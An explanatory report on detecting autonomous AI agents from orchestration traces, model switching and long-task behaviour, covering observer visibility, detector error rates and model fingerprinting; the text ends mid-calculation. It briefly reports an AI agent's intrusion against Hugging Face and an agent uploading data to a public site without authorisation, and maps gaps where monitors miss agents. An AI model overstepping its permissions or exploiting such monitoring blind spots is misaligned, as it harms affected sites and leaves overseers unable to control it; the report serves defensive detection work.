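# Detecting autonomous AI agents from orchestration, model switching and long-task behaviour

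## What counts as autonomous AI activity, and who can observe it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works through a task in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next one. Programmers adopted agents first. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering made up nearly half of 998,481 actions sampled from customers of Anthropic's Claude models.

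Detecting agents means inferring from records, such as server logs or network traffic, that an agent produced some activity. Employers want to know which agents run on company laptops, and websites want to know whether a visitor is a person. After an intrusion like the one that OpenAI's agents carried out against the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026, the victim wants to know whose agent it was. Some agents are commercial products with names that a detector can look up. Others are homemade. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that a working agent fits in a few dozen lines of Python and needs no installer. An observer has to identify homemade agents largely by what they do and which services they contact. Three patterns of behaviour might reveal an agent: many workers with one goal, calls that switch between language models, and long tasks that proceed in small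 steps without a person's input.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. The model only turns text into text. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, does everything else. It passes the model inputs, runs its tools and keeps its state. Suppose a developer asks such an agent to fix a failing test in a program that reads dates.

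1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the developer's request. It sends the prompt to the model.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something. Here it asks for the test to run.
3. The harness runs the test and appends the output to the prompt: the program rejects 29 February.
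4. The harness sends the longer prompt back. The model now asks to read the file that handles dates, and on the following call it asks for a change to one line.
5. After the change the model asks for the test again, and this time the test passes.
6. The model replies with a message for the developer and no tool call, which ends the loop.

The developer wrote one sentence, and the harness then made five model calls and ran four tools in an order nobody had set beforehand. If the first test run had shown a missing library, the second action would have been different. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user.

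Codex sends the whole history with every call, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before. If the first prompt has P tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and each step adds d more, n calls send nP + dn(n−1)/2 tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of n. When the history passes a set limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version and carries on.

### Workflows and agents

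Many programs call a language model without giving it this freedom. The usual distinction between workflows and agents comes from Anthropic's December 2024 guide, *Building effective agents*. In a workflow, models and tools follow a path that a programmer has fixed in code, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. A nightly script that runs the tests, sends any error to a model and emails the model's explanation to the team is a workflow, however good the explanation is, because it follows the same three steps every night.

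Researchers still use the distinction. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, uses it to describe how developers choose a design. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) draws a similar line between agents and older automation such as trading bots. An observer could mostly list in advance what a trading bot might do and how it might fail, which nobody can do for an agent.

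The line between workflows and agents is not always clear. Anthropic's guide classifies one design as a workflow even though its central model divides a task into subtasks that no programmer specified, which is close to what the guide means by an agent. For its 2026 usage study, Anthropic defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, which would include some fixed workflows. Canale and Soulis require an agent to have access to a language model, a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and tools that act on its surroundings. Any count of agents therefore depends on the definition used, and two detectors may disagree about a program without either being wrong.

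### Four separate questions

The phrase "autonomous AI activity" combines four questions that need different evidence: whether the activity is automated, whether a language model is choosing the steps, whether a person is supervising, and whether the activity is authorised. Four cases show that the answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others.

| Case | Automated? | Model chooses the steps? | Person supervises? | Authorised? |
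|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled backup | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Coding assistant whose user approves each command | Yes, between approvals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research agent left to work overnight | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent that acts outside its permission | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |

Any one answer can change while the others stay the same. If an employee installs the backup program against company rules, only the last column changes. If the employee also installs the coding assistant against the rules but still approves every command, the agent is closely supervised but unauthorised.

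Automation is the easiest of the four to establish, since regular timing or speed alone is often enough, but it is the least informative about AI. It is much harder to establish whether a model chooses the steps. Canale and Soulis illustrate the difficulty with "behavioural twins". One twin is an agent that keeps a connection open to a model and runs commands between replies. The other is the same program connected to a different online service, such as a catalogue of software packages. Both produce the same tree of processes and pattern of connections, so a detector that looks only at those two features must flag both programs or neither. Canale and Soulis concede that richer features, such as the rhythm in which a model's reply streams back, might separate real agents from real automation.

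Agents can be supervised to different degrees. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve every action by default, but they can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers, where a turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it stops. They had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, so an observer who assumed that actions without approval were unsupervised would misjudge many of them.

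Whether an activity is authorised depends on a rule that someone has made, and that rule is seldom visible in the activity itself. Canale and Soulis therefore treat authorisation as a matter of identity and policy. It applies to both tools and actions, since an organisation may approve a tool but forbid some of the things it can do. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) describe a case disclosed by OpenAI in which an agent on a legitimate task uploaded data to a public website without authorisation. Checking the agent against a list of approved software would not have revealed the problem. Corporate IT departments routinely deal with the opposite case, an unapproved tool doing harmless work.

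### Three candidate indicators

An indicator is an observable pattern that makes one explanation of an activity more likely than another. None of the three indicators below is enough to answer all four questions, and ordinary software produces patterns similar to each.

Orchestration is the division of work among several agents or model calls and the collection of their results. Ge and colleagues describe Claude Research, in which a lead agent hands searches to subagents that run in parallel and then combines their findings. A subagent is an agent that gets part of a task from another agent, and a swarm is a large set of agents whose actions serve a shared objective. In records, orchestration may appear as a burst of similar activities that start together and end in one place. Tools that compile large programs also start many processes at once and gather the results, so this pattern alone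 is weak evidence of AI activity. A division of labour that changes with the findings would point to a model.

Model switching means using more than one language model within a single task. Developers often do this to save money. Anthropic, for example, recommends sending easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model. That recommendation is for workflows, and a customer-service system can follow it without using an agent. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation changes models partway through, the provider can no longer reuse the computation it has stored for the earlier part of the prompt. Developers therefore have some reason to switch models between subtasks rather than within a running thread. Aggregators resell many companies' models through one address, so a switch behind an aggregator may not change the destination of the traffic.

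Task decomposition is the splitting of a goal into smaller steps that a system carries out separately, and it matters most for long-horizon tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions, actions or exchanges with the environment between its start and its completion. Horizon differs from elapsed time, since a backup may run for six hours without making one such decision, while an agent can take dozens of steps in minutes. A third measure is the time that a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand exceeded roughly 42 minutes. Anthropic, which presented these figures together in February 2026, warned against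 comparing them directly, because METR's estimate describes task difficulty and the Claude Code figures describe elapsed time. A detector that relies on session length also measures only elapsed time.

### Who can see what

The observer is the party whose records serve for detection. Each holds a different fragment of the activity.

| Observer | Orchestration | Model switching | Long task in steps |
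|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Sees simultaneous requests from an account; often cannot tie them into one session | Sees switches among its own models; cannot see calls to other providers or to models on the user's machine | Sees the history inside a request; cannot see the effects of actions outside it or a person's later review |
| Network operator | Sees parallel encrypted connections; cannot see which program opened them | Sees connections to different services; cannot see which model an aggregator uses | Sees duration, volume and timing; cannot read the steps |
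| Computer owner | Sees the processes that an agent starts; cannot see subagents in a provider's cloud | Sees settings and connections; cannot see a switch behind an aggregator | Sees commands, files and contacted hosts; cannot see work done elsewhere |
| Website | Sees requests to its own pages; cannot see workers that are busy on other sites | Has no direct view | Sees the order and timing of its own part of the task; cannot see the rest |
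| Outside researcher | Sees public traces and whatever companies disclose; usually cannot see how agents divided the work | Sees it only where someone names the models | Sees finished work and its dates; cannot see most steps in between |

The model provider looks like the best placed of the five, because a late request from an agent such as Codex can carry the instructions, the tool outputs and most of the task's history. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace agents to their owners, which assumes that the provider logs an account and a session identifier for every call. Providers, however, have a full view of only certain products and customers. Anthropic says it can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but has no reliable way to group other customers' independent requests into sessions. According to Bolin, some OpenAI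 customers opt out of having their data stored at all.

Network operators can watch many services at once but, as Canale and Soulis observe, they can't distinguish an approved application from an unapproved script when both call the same provider. They also miss laptops that leave the company network and models that run locally. Statistical analysis of encrypted traffic can reveal more, but it requires trained classifiers and gives probabilistic answers.

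The computer's owner can observe an agent in the most detail. An agent usually logs its own actions, but Bühler and colleagues show that these logs are incomplete. When an agent runs a helper script, the log records the command but not the files the script reads or the hosts it contacts. Their tool therefore runs the agent in an isolated environment and records activity at the level of the operating system, which captures every program the agent starts. The owner has to prepare this environment beforehand. A company that only manages employees' laptops will have less detailed records, and an agent that runs entirely in a provider's cloud leaves nothing on the laptop.

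*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of how a hostile website might work out what an agent is doing, lists what the site's operator can observe. The operator can log which of the site's addresses the agent requests, how often, in what order and when, but cannot see the user's original instruction or the agent's traffic to other sites.

Outside researchers have to rely on public information, but software development is unusually open. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The study estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% of the projects already used coding agents. Such a study can measure adoption, but it provides little evidence of whether anyone was watching while the agent worked.

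No row of the table is complete, and gaps can remain even when two parties each hold good records. Chocron and colleagues describe how the affected site sees the actions and source addresses, while the provider sees the model calls and the account. Neither can link an agent to an account alone. Tang and Saadé report a more ordinary version of the problem inside organisations, where even administrators may not know whether a person, an agent or both performed an action.

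### Measuring a detector's mistakes

A detector can flag a session that doesn't involve an agent or miss one that does. The invented counts below describe 1,000 sessions on a company's computers, 100 of which involve an agent.

| | Agent | No agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the property the detector looks for, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The true positive rate is the share of those cases that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of the other cases that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the property, here 90 of 135, or about 67%. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is about 33% here. The gap between the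 two grows as agents become rarer.

A classifier's errors can also be mostly of one kind. Anthropic had Claude judge whether a person was involved in each tool call, and it found one in 73% of calls. When staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right where it had found no person, but it sometimes found one where there was none. Because of these false positives, 73% is best read as an upper bound on human involvement.

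All four numbers depend on what the detector is meant to detect. Suppose the company cares only about unsupervised agents, which account for 30 of the 100 agent sessions, and the detector flags 27 of those 30. The true positive rate is still 90%. But the 63 flagged sessions in which a person was supervising an agent now count as false positives, along with the 45 that involved no agent, so precision falls from 67% to 20% even though the detector has flagged the same sessions.

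## What traces does orchestration leave?

Long tasks give developers a reason to use an orchestrating agent, or coordinator, with several subagents. A single agent's prompt grows with every call, and models become less reliable as old material builds up in it. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists relief from this "context rot" as a benefit of subagents, which each start with their own short history. Orchestration can also save tokens. If each step adds d tokens, the formula in the previous section gives 780d tokens of accumulated history for a single agent that makes 40 calls, and 180d in total for four subagents that make ten calls each.

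### How a coordinator works

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes coordinators that decide during the task how to divide the work.

1. The coordinator splits the goal into subtasks.
2. It starts subagents and chooses four things for each: a role, a model, a set of tools and a starting context.
3. It sends out the subtasks and waits while the subagents work, often at the same time.
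4. It compares the results, merges them and decides whether it needs more.
5. If a subagent has failed, it can give the work to another one or change the subtask.

Only some of these steps leave an entry in a log. The harness can record when a subagent starts, receives a message, finishes, times out or crashes. Splitting and merging happen inside the coordinator's reasoning, as Gao and colleagues explain in the instructions for their automated judge. An observer has to infer them from the subtasks the coordinator sends out and what it does after the results come back.

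The model provider sees an orchestrated task as several histories rather than one. These histories may start within seconds of one another and grow in parallel. The coordinator's history contains little of the subagents' work beyond their final reports.

Systems also differ in when they reassign work. In some frameworks, a developer or a planning program fixes the division of labour before the task begins. In AOrchestra, a 2026 system, the coordinator waits for one subagent to finish before it creates the next with new settings. POrchestra, Feng and colleagues' system, lets a subagent pause mid-task, report an obstacle and request a new goal, more tools or a larger budget. The subagent then continues with its history intact. A log of when subagents start and stop would show AOrchestra's adjustment as a new subagent, but it would not show POrchestra's unless it also recorded messages.

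A system that waits for a subagent to finish before making adjustments responds late to problems. Suppose a subagent must run for at least 40 steps to do coherent work, its settings are equally likely to stop suiting the task at any step, and the coordinator must step in within 10 steps to save the work. Feng and colleagues derive a bound showing that a system that adjusts only between subagents will then step in soon enough at most 10/40, or 25%, of the time. Anyone watching such a system should expect a delay between the start of the trouble and a visible change of plan.

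### Stars and networks

In the star arrangement described so far, each subagent communicates only with the coordinator. In a network, agents exchange messages directly or through something they share, such as a folder or a message board. Five agents have four links in a star and up to ten in a network. The coordinator of a star takes part in every message, but if five agents in a network all write to one another equally often, each takes part in only 40% of the messages. The share of messages that involve the busiest agent is therefore a simple measure of how centralised a system is.

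Star orchestration leaves logs in which one parent session starts several child sessions and receives their results before giving a final answer. An observer who finds the parent session can usually use its records to find the children.

The agents in a network may have no common parent, and a finding may pass through several of them before one acts on it. To connect their sessions, an observer needs their messages or access to the shared folder or board. The activity may also have no clear end. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* that agents without a supervisor can talk endlessly without converging on the goal. A log of this would show many messages and few actions.

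Some systems combine a star and a network. If a coordinator starts four workers that then leave notes for each other in a folder, the computer's process records show a star, because the coordinator started every worker, but the workers share their findings as a network.

### Measures an observer could compute

Suppose an online shop's orders have been failing since morning, and the owner asks an agent to find the cause. The coordinator starts four workers. Worker A reads the error log, B checks the database, C reads recent changes to the shop's code, and D looks at the payment company's status page. The times below are invented and show minutes and seconds since the request.

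| Time | Event | Workers running afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Coordinator receives the request | 0 |
| 0:10 | Coordinator starts A, B, C and D | 4 |
| 1:10 | A reports that the failures began at 09:14, and finishes | 3 |
| 1:20 | Coordinator sends this time to C | 3 |
| 1:30 | C searches for code changes made shortly before 09:14 | 3 |
| 2:00 | B reports a healthy database and finishes | 2 |
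| 2:20 | D fails because the status page requires a login | 1 |
| 2:30 | Coordinator asks B to look for payment errors in the shop's own records | 2 |
| 3:10 | C identifies a faulty change and finishes | 1 |
| 3:30 | B finds no payment errors and finishes | 0 |
| 3:50 | Coordinator answers the owner | 0 |

Each parent has four children. Peak concurrency, the largest number of workers running at once, is also four, but lasts only one minute.

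Gao and colleagues instead use what they call the parallelism rate, which is the average number of workers running while at least one is active. If n_k workers run during an interval of length Δt_k, the rate is Σ n_kΔt_k / Σ Δt_k. Here the workers ran for a total of 540 seconds within a 200-second period, so the rate is 2.7.

A second formula from the same study, parallelism gain, estimates how much time the overlap saved. It divides the combined duration of all model and tool calls by the time the task took. If calls filled all of the workers' 540 seconds and the coordinator's own calls took another 50, the gain for this 230-second task is 590/230, or about 2.6. A value near 1 would mean the steps had effectively run one after another.

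Similarity of targets measures how far the workers' sessions touch the same things. One way to compute it is to divide the number of targets that two sessions share by the number that either touched. Suppose A opened the error log and the orders table, while B opened the orders table and the payments table. They share one target out of three, which gives 0.33. If no other pair overlaps, the average over all six pairs is about 0.06. A sensible division of labour keeps this number low, because there is little point in two workers reading the same file. Comparing subjects instead of files would make all four workers look alike, but someone would have to judge which subjects count as the same.

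Worker C used worker A's finding in a search at 1:30, 20 seconds after A reported it at 1:10. This delay is easy to measure when the finding is a distinctive value such as 09:14, but much harder when it is a general idea that C might have had anyway.

An observer can measure how the division of work changes after a failure by comparing the open subtasks before and after it. When D failed, only C's and D's subtasks were open. The coordinator left C's alone and replaced D's with a different one, which it gave to B, so half of the open subtasks changed. The kind of change is also worth recording. Here the worker, the source of information and the wording of the subtask all changed.

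The shop's owner could compute all of these measures if the harness kept a full log. The payment company saw only D, so it could compute none of them. A network operator would have to estimate the starts and overlaps from encrypted connections.

### What controlled studies measured

Gao and colleagues compared ten models as coordinators on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. One kind of task was to download the right files from a simulated website full of drafts and duplicates, and another was to find the cause of a software failure. The coordinator could not use tools or answer the question itself, so it had to delegate. All ten coordinators drew their subagents from the same pool of six models.

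GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, had the lowest, 25.2. Even GPT-5.4 scored only about 10 both at finding the causes of software failures and in a treasure hunt where the coordinator had to direct scouts and carriers across a hidden map.

The study also used a language model to grade how well each coordinator handled decomposition, delegation and aggregation (merging the results). Aggregation consistently received the lowest grades, and weaker models did especially badly at it. The grades correlated with a human's at between 0.68 and 0.79, so they are a fair guide to which coordinators did better. Poor aggregation matters for detection because part of a star's trace is that results return to one place. If a coordinator collects four reports and ignores three, its later actions will contain little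 evidence that those three workers belonged to the same task.

Models also differed in how much work they ran in parallel, and more parallel work did not mean better results. Kimi K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate but came ninth of the ten in average score. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest parallelism gain with only a moderate rate. A detector with a fixed threshold for concurrency would therefore catch some coordinators more easily than others.

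A detector that looks for bursts of simultaneous workers could also miss a capable system completely. AOrchestra uses one subagent at a time, so it would produce no such burst. Gao and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.4 as its coordinator on a task that involved collecting facts from the web into a table. It scored 38.55, and the parallel system with the same coordinator scored 38.67.

Zhu and colleagues studied a different property, namely how certain a coordinator is about which worker to call next. At each step the coordinator gives every worker i a probability p_i, and the scheduling entropy is

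H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

If the coordinator is certain, H is 0. If it is torn equally between two workers, H is 1 bit. The experiments used seven workers, for which the maximum is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. The researchers assembled 679 tasks and, for six of the models they tested, fitted the change in entropy over time with the equation

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The sine term describes a coordinator that wavers between workers and gradually settles. A sets the size of the swings, ω their speed, γ how quickly they fade and φ where they start. The logarithmic term describes a slow rise in uncertainty as the history gets longer. β sets the strength of that rise, and H₀ is a constant.

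DeepSeek-V3.1 had the fastest swings (ω = 3.42) and was the most sensitive to a growing history (β = 1.37). Its accuracy dropped from 92% to 22% at the second step. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed much more slowly (ω = 0.55), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least sensitive to its history (β = 0.87). Claude also got the largest share of individual steps right, about 61% against DeepSeek's 43%, yet both completed just under 30% of the tasks. When GPT-5 did less reasoning before each decision, its share of correct steps rose from 25% to 30% and its token use fell by about 69%. Zhu and colleagues think a model's long reasoning crowds out the workers' reports.

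These differences don't reliably identify a model, because the task affects the curve at least as much as the model does. A ranged from 2.87 to 8.42 across the six models, and across conditions it ranged from 0.49 with clean data to 9.85 with deliberately inserted errors. The equation also has six adjustable parameters and the fit covers six steps, so a close fit is weak evidence for the theory behind it. Most of the fitted values of A exceed the maximum entropy of 2.8 bits, so A can't be the coordinator's actual entropy. An outside observer would also need many runs of similar tasks to estimate the probabilities behind the coordinator's choices, because a log records only which worker the coordinator called.

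Both studies ran known coordinators in harnesses that the researchers had built, with complete records of what happened, so neither tests detection in real deployments. Neither study ran ordinary job schedulers for comparison, which means they can't provide a false positive rate.

### A fleet that changed browsers in two days

Cequence Security (2026), which sells bot protection, published a case from live traffic in November. According to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, new traffic began reaching a large telecom carrier's sites the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent. Within three weeks, this traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in to customers' accounts, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts. They presented themselves as an ordinary desktop browser.

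A browser update exposed the suspicious traffic. The new version's share of that traffic went from almost nothing to around 98% in about 48 hours, while the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it. People's browsers update at different times, depending on when each person restarts the program, but an operator that runs its browsers in the cloud can update them all together.

The jump is good evidence that one operator managed the whole fleet, but it doesn't show that a language model was choosing the steps. A company that tests websites with hundreds of identical browsers would produce the same jump. The launch date and the kind of errands make an agent more likely, and Cequence treated the traffic as coming from agents. As a vendor, Cequence has a commercial interest in such findings, so the figures need independent confirmation.

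A centrally managed fleet may not be orchestrated either. Meta's personal agent Muse works from a browser on a virtual machine in the cloud. DataDome, another bot-protection vendor, found that Muse's traffic followed its users' daily pattern rather than a scheduled crawl's, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). A thousand such browsers under the same administrator might change version on the same day without sharing an objective, because each would be running errands for a different person.

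### Ordinary software with the same shape

Three kinds of ordinary automation especially resemble an orchestrated task. Distributed data processing spreads a large calculation over many machines, parallel test systems run a program's tests on several workers at once, and crawler fleets divide web pages among many fetchers. All three can have one parent, many children and high concurrency, so those measures can't distinguish them from agents.

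| System | How it divides work | Does one worker's finding affect another? | What it does after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Same operation on different portions of the data | Yes, at stages fixed in advance | Runs the same portion again, often on another machine |
| Parallel tests | Different tests from an existing list | Rarely | Repeats the test or reports the failure |
| Crawler fleet | Different sites or pages | Yes, when one worker finds a link that another fetches | Tries the same page later |
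| Orchestrating agent | Subtasks that a model chooses | Yes, through the coordinator or directly | May retry, or may change the worker, tools, model or subtask |

Similar targets can even be a misleading sign of orchestration. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* describes about 6.3 million requests in one day that were disguised as traffic from well-known AI bots and sought private files. Fastly, a company that delivers and protects websites, traced 94% of them to roughly 1,600 internet addresses, which shared one list of 96 file names. The sessions therefore had nearly identical targets, but a simple script can work through a fixed list. The four workers in the shop example, by contrast, had almost no targets in common.

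The speed with which one worker uses another's finding has a similar weakness. In a crawler fleet, one worker may put a link in a shared queue and another may fetch the page a second later. That is faster than the 20 seconds in the shop example, although no model is involved. How a worker uses the finding is more informative than how quickly it does so. The second crawler treats the new link like any other, whereas worker C changed the way it searched because of what A had found.

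Runtime reassignment looks more promising, but job schedulers, which assign work in these systems, also retry jobs and rebalance workloads. If a machine fails, a scheduler gives its work to another. If a machine is slow, some schedulers start a second copy of the job elsewhere and keep whichever result arrives first. They may also split a portion of data that proves too large, or let an idle test worker take tests from a busy one. An observer who records only that one worker stopped and another took over will count all of these as reassignment.

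The content of the new subtask distinguishes the two better. After D's failure, an ordinary scheduler would have requested the same status page again, perhaps from a different machine. The coordinator instead looked for payment errors elsewhere. A programmer could have written that substitution as a rule, so a single case is weak evidence. But if twenty different failures lead to a dozen different subtasks, each suited to its error, a fixed program is an unlikely explanation, because someone would have had to foresee every failure.

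This test needs a record of what each worker had to do, usually the harness's log or the text of the model calls. It will miss agents that simply try again or never run into trouble. Its error rate is unknown.

Agents also use schedulers. A coding agent may start a parallel test run to check a change, and the computer's owner then sees dozens of processes begin at once under one parent process. The test system creates this burst, so it would look the same whether an agent or a developer ran the command.

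## Does switching between models indicate an autonomous agent?

A change of model is weak evidence, on its own, of an autonomous agent. Chatbots and mail-sorting programs also switch models, and many agents use the same model from start to finish. A task with many subagents may involve several models, because a coordinator can choose a different one for each subagent.

### Why one task may use several models

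To save money, developers can have a strong model plan a task and a cheaper one carry it out. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, part of the Claude Code manual, describes one such setting, called opusplan. The agent plans with Opus and switches to Sonnet, a cheaper model, when it starts writing code.

In other designs, such as the one described in Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, a cheaper model like Sonnet runs the whole task and can call a stronger model for advice. The advisor receives the full transcript and returns a plan or a correction, typically 1,400 to 1,800 tokens long including its reasoning. The cheaper model determines when to call the advisor, whereas opusplan always switches models between planning and execution.

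Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* contrasts this design with a common one in which a large model coordinates smaller ones. Developers can set up the common design in Claude Code by giving a subagent its own model. But the main built-in subagents normally use the same model as the conversation that started them, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. A Claude Code session can therefore run several subagents without switching models.

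A router is a program that picks a model for each prompt. Microsoft trained one on hundreds of thousands of examples to predict which model will handle a prompt best. It processes the whole request, including the conversation so far and the list of tools, and customers can set it to favour cost, quality or a balance. Microsoft recommends the router for chatbots and customer support as well as for agents.

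Fallbacks send a request to a second model when the first one fails. The aggregator OpenRouter offers them, and its *Model Fallbacks* lists triggers including outages, rate limits, overlong prompts and refusals by content moderation. Claude Code's fallbacks cover outages and overload but not rate limits, and last only until the user's next message. A short outage can therefore cause two switches, one to the substitute and one back.

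Claude Code also switches models for safety reasons. Several recent Claude models run with classifiers that look for cybersecurity and biology content. If a classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5, Claude Code by default reruns it on an older model, Opus 5 for biology or Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, and the session stays on that model. Anthropic warns that this can happen on the first request, because Claude Code sends information about the user's project along with it. A biologist might trigger a switch before asking for anything unusual, so such a switch isn't a reliable sign of misuse.

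A switch between models can come from a user's command, a setting, an outage, a classifier, a router or an agent's own decision. Only the last is direct evidence that a language model is choosing the steps, and a log that lists only the time and model of each call doesn't show whether an agent decided to switch.

### Who can see a switch

Gateways are programs or services that pass calls on to many companies' models. The aggregators mentioned earlier are one kind, and some companies run their own with software such as LiteLLM. An example in LiteLLM's documentation tries two OpenAI models first, then falls back to Claude Sonnet 5. If both OpenAI models fail and Claude succeeds, OpenAI's logs contain the two failed requests and Anthropic's contain the successful one. Only the gateway has a record of all three attempts and the switch between companies.

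Anthropic might still find evidence of a switch that happens partway through a task, because the request will usually include earlier replies that no Claude model wrote. A provider that keeps its own outputs could check for such replies. The check would show that they came from somewhere else, but not which model produced them.

A gateway can keep quite detailed records without storing any text. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic without access to the prompts or replies. Each record gave the time, the model, the company that served it, the number of tokens and whether the request used tools. Such records are enough to count switches if the gateway can tell which calls belong to the same task, but they don't show whether a call was for planning or execution.

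Observers also need to distinguish a change of model from a change of host. Several companies may serve the same open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. OpenRouter moves requests between such hosts by default when one fails, but customers have to opt in to fallbacks that change the model. An observer who counted every change of host as a change of model would overestimate how often the model changed.

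Model names can be misleading too. In Claude Code, the short name "opus" currently means Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's service but Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, and its meaning changes as Anthropic releases new versions. A log that records only the short name won't show those changes. The name returned with each reply is more reliable. OpenRouter and Microsoft's router both report which model answered, even if the customer asked for a different one or left the choice to the router.

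The advisor tool is harder to spot because both models run inside a single request. The main token counts in the response leave out the advisor's tokens, which appear only in a more detailed breakdown. If the developer's log stores one model name per request, it won't show the switch. An outsider watching the encrypted connection would see one request to one company.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in 2024 that people can split harmful work across several models, so providers may need to share information to detect harmful activity that looks harmless in each company's own records.

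### Identifying a model from its outputs

An observer with no record of the model's name has to infer it. A fingerprint is a set of features that can identify a particular program, model or agent. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes black-box fingerprinting, which uses only a model's replies to queries, from white-box fingerprinting, which examines the model's internal workings.

Fingerprints come from traits a model already has, whereas a watermark is a signal the developer adds. Black-box methods suit outside observers, but *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that they are less reliable because a model's replies vary between runs.

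One way to deal with this variation is to ask the same short question many times. Suppose that when asked for a colour, one model names blue in 70% of its replies and another in 40%. A single reply reveals little, but a hundred will usually be enough to tell the two models apart. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) applied this idea to 165 models, using ten kinds of task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Each reply was a single token, and the roughly 326,000 requests cost less than $35 in total.

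The researchers then measured how well the replies could confirm a model's identity. The equal error rate was 7.3% with the full set of questions and 10.6% with about 120 queries. This is the error rate at the threshold where the test is as likely to reject the right model as to accept a wrong one. A task with only 12 model calls could not supply that many samples, even if the observer could choose the questions.

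Most observers of an agent can't choose its prompts. A website, for example, has only the text that the agent sends. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) distinguishes methods that query a model from methods that analyse existing text, such as FDLLM, a language model trained to recognise the writing styles of other models. The second kind is closer to what a website would need, but an agent's visit may consist of a few clicks and a search term, which is very little text to analyse.

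A method that is accurate in development can also fail on new models. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether the number of tokens a service counts in a given prompt can help identify related models. Models from different families often split the same text differently, so matching counts might suggest a common family. The method made no mistakes on the models used to develop it. On new models, with the threshold fixed in advance, it could assess only half of the cases, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs.

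Customers face a similar problem when they want to know whether they are getting the model they pay for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how providers might serve a smaller model, a modified version or a model from another family under the advertised name. A provider could do this for only some requests, switching between models without the customer knowing.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a different model wrote some of a provider's replies by calculating how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. Legitimate settings, such as a higher temperature (more randomness in word choice), shift the scores of all the replies together, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that remain unusual at any temperature. Across 26 honest services, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, the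 test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 test settings.

These are good results for an audit, but they don't transfer easily to agents. The test gives one result for a batch of replies and doesn't identify which ones came from the substitute, so it couldn't locate a switch within a task. It also requires scoring text with the claimed model, which is easiest for open-weight models like the two in the experiment. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that audits in general have another weakness, because a dishonest provider that recognises the test questions could answer them with the genuine model. Even a correct result would show only that the provider had changed the model, which has no bearing on whether the customer was running an agent.

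### Two measures of switching

Suppose an observer has a complete log of the model and step type for every call. Two simple measures could describe the switching, though both are illustrations, not established tests for agents.

The first measure is the share of pairs of consecutive calls that use different models. It depends heavily on the order of the calls. For example, an agent might make 4 planning calls on model A and 8 execution calls on model B. If it does all its planning first, only one of the 11 consecutive pairs contains a switch, or 9%. If it repeats a cycle of one planning call and two execution calls, 7 of the 11 pairs do, or 64%.

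The second is the mutual information between the type of step and the model, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. If p(s, m) is the share of calls with step type s and model m, the mutual information in bits is

I = Σ p(s, m) log₂ [p(s, m) / (p(s) p(m))]

A third of the agent's calls are for planning and a third use model A. Since these are the same calls, the fraction in the brackets is (1/3) / (1/3 × 1/3), or 3. For execution on model B it is (2/3) / (2/3 × 2/3), or 1.5. The other two combinations never occur and add nothing, so

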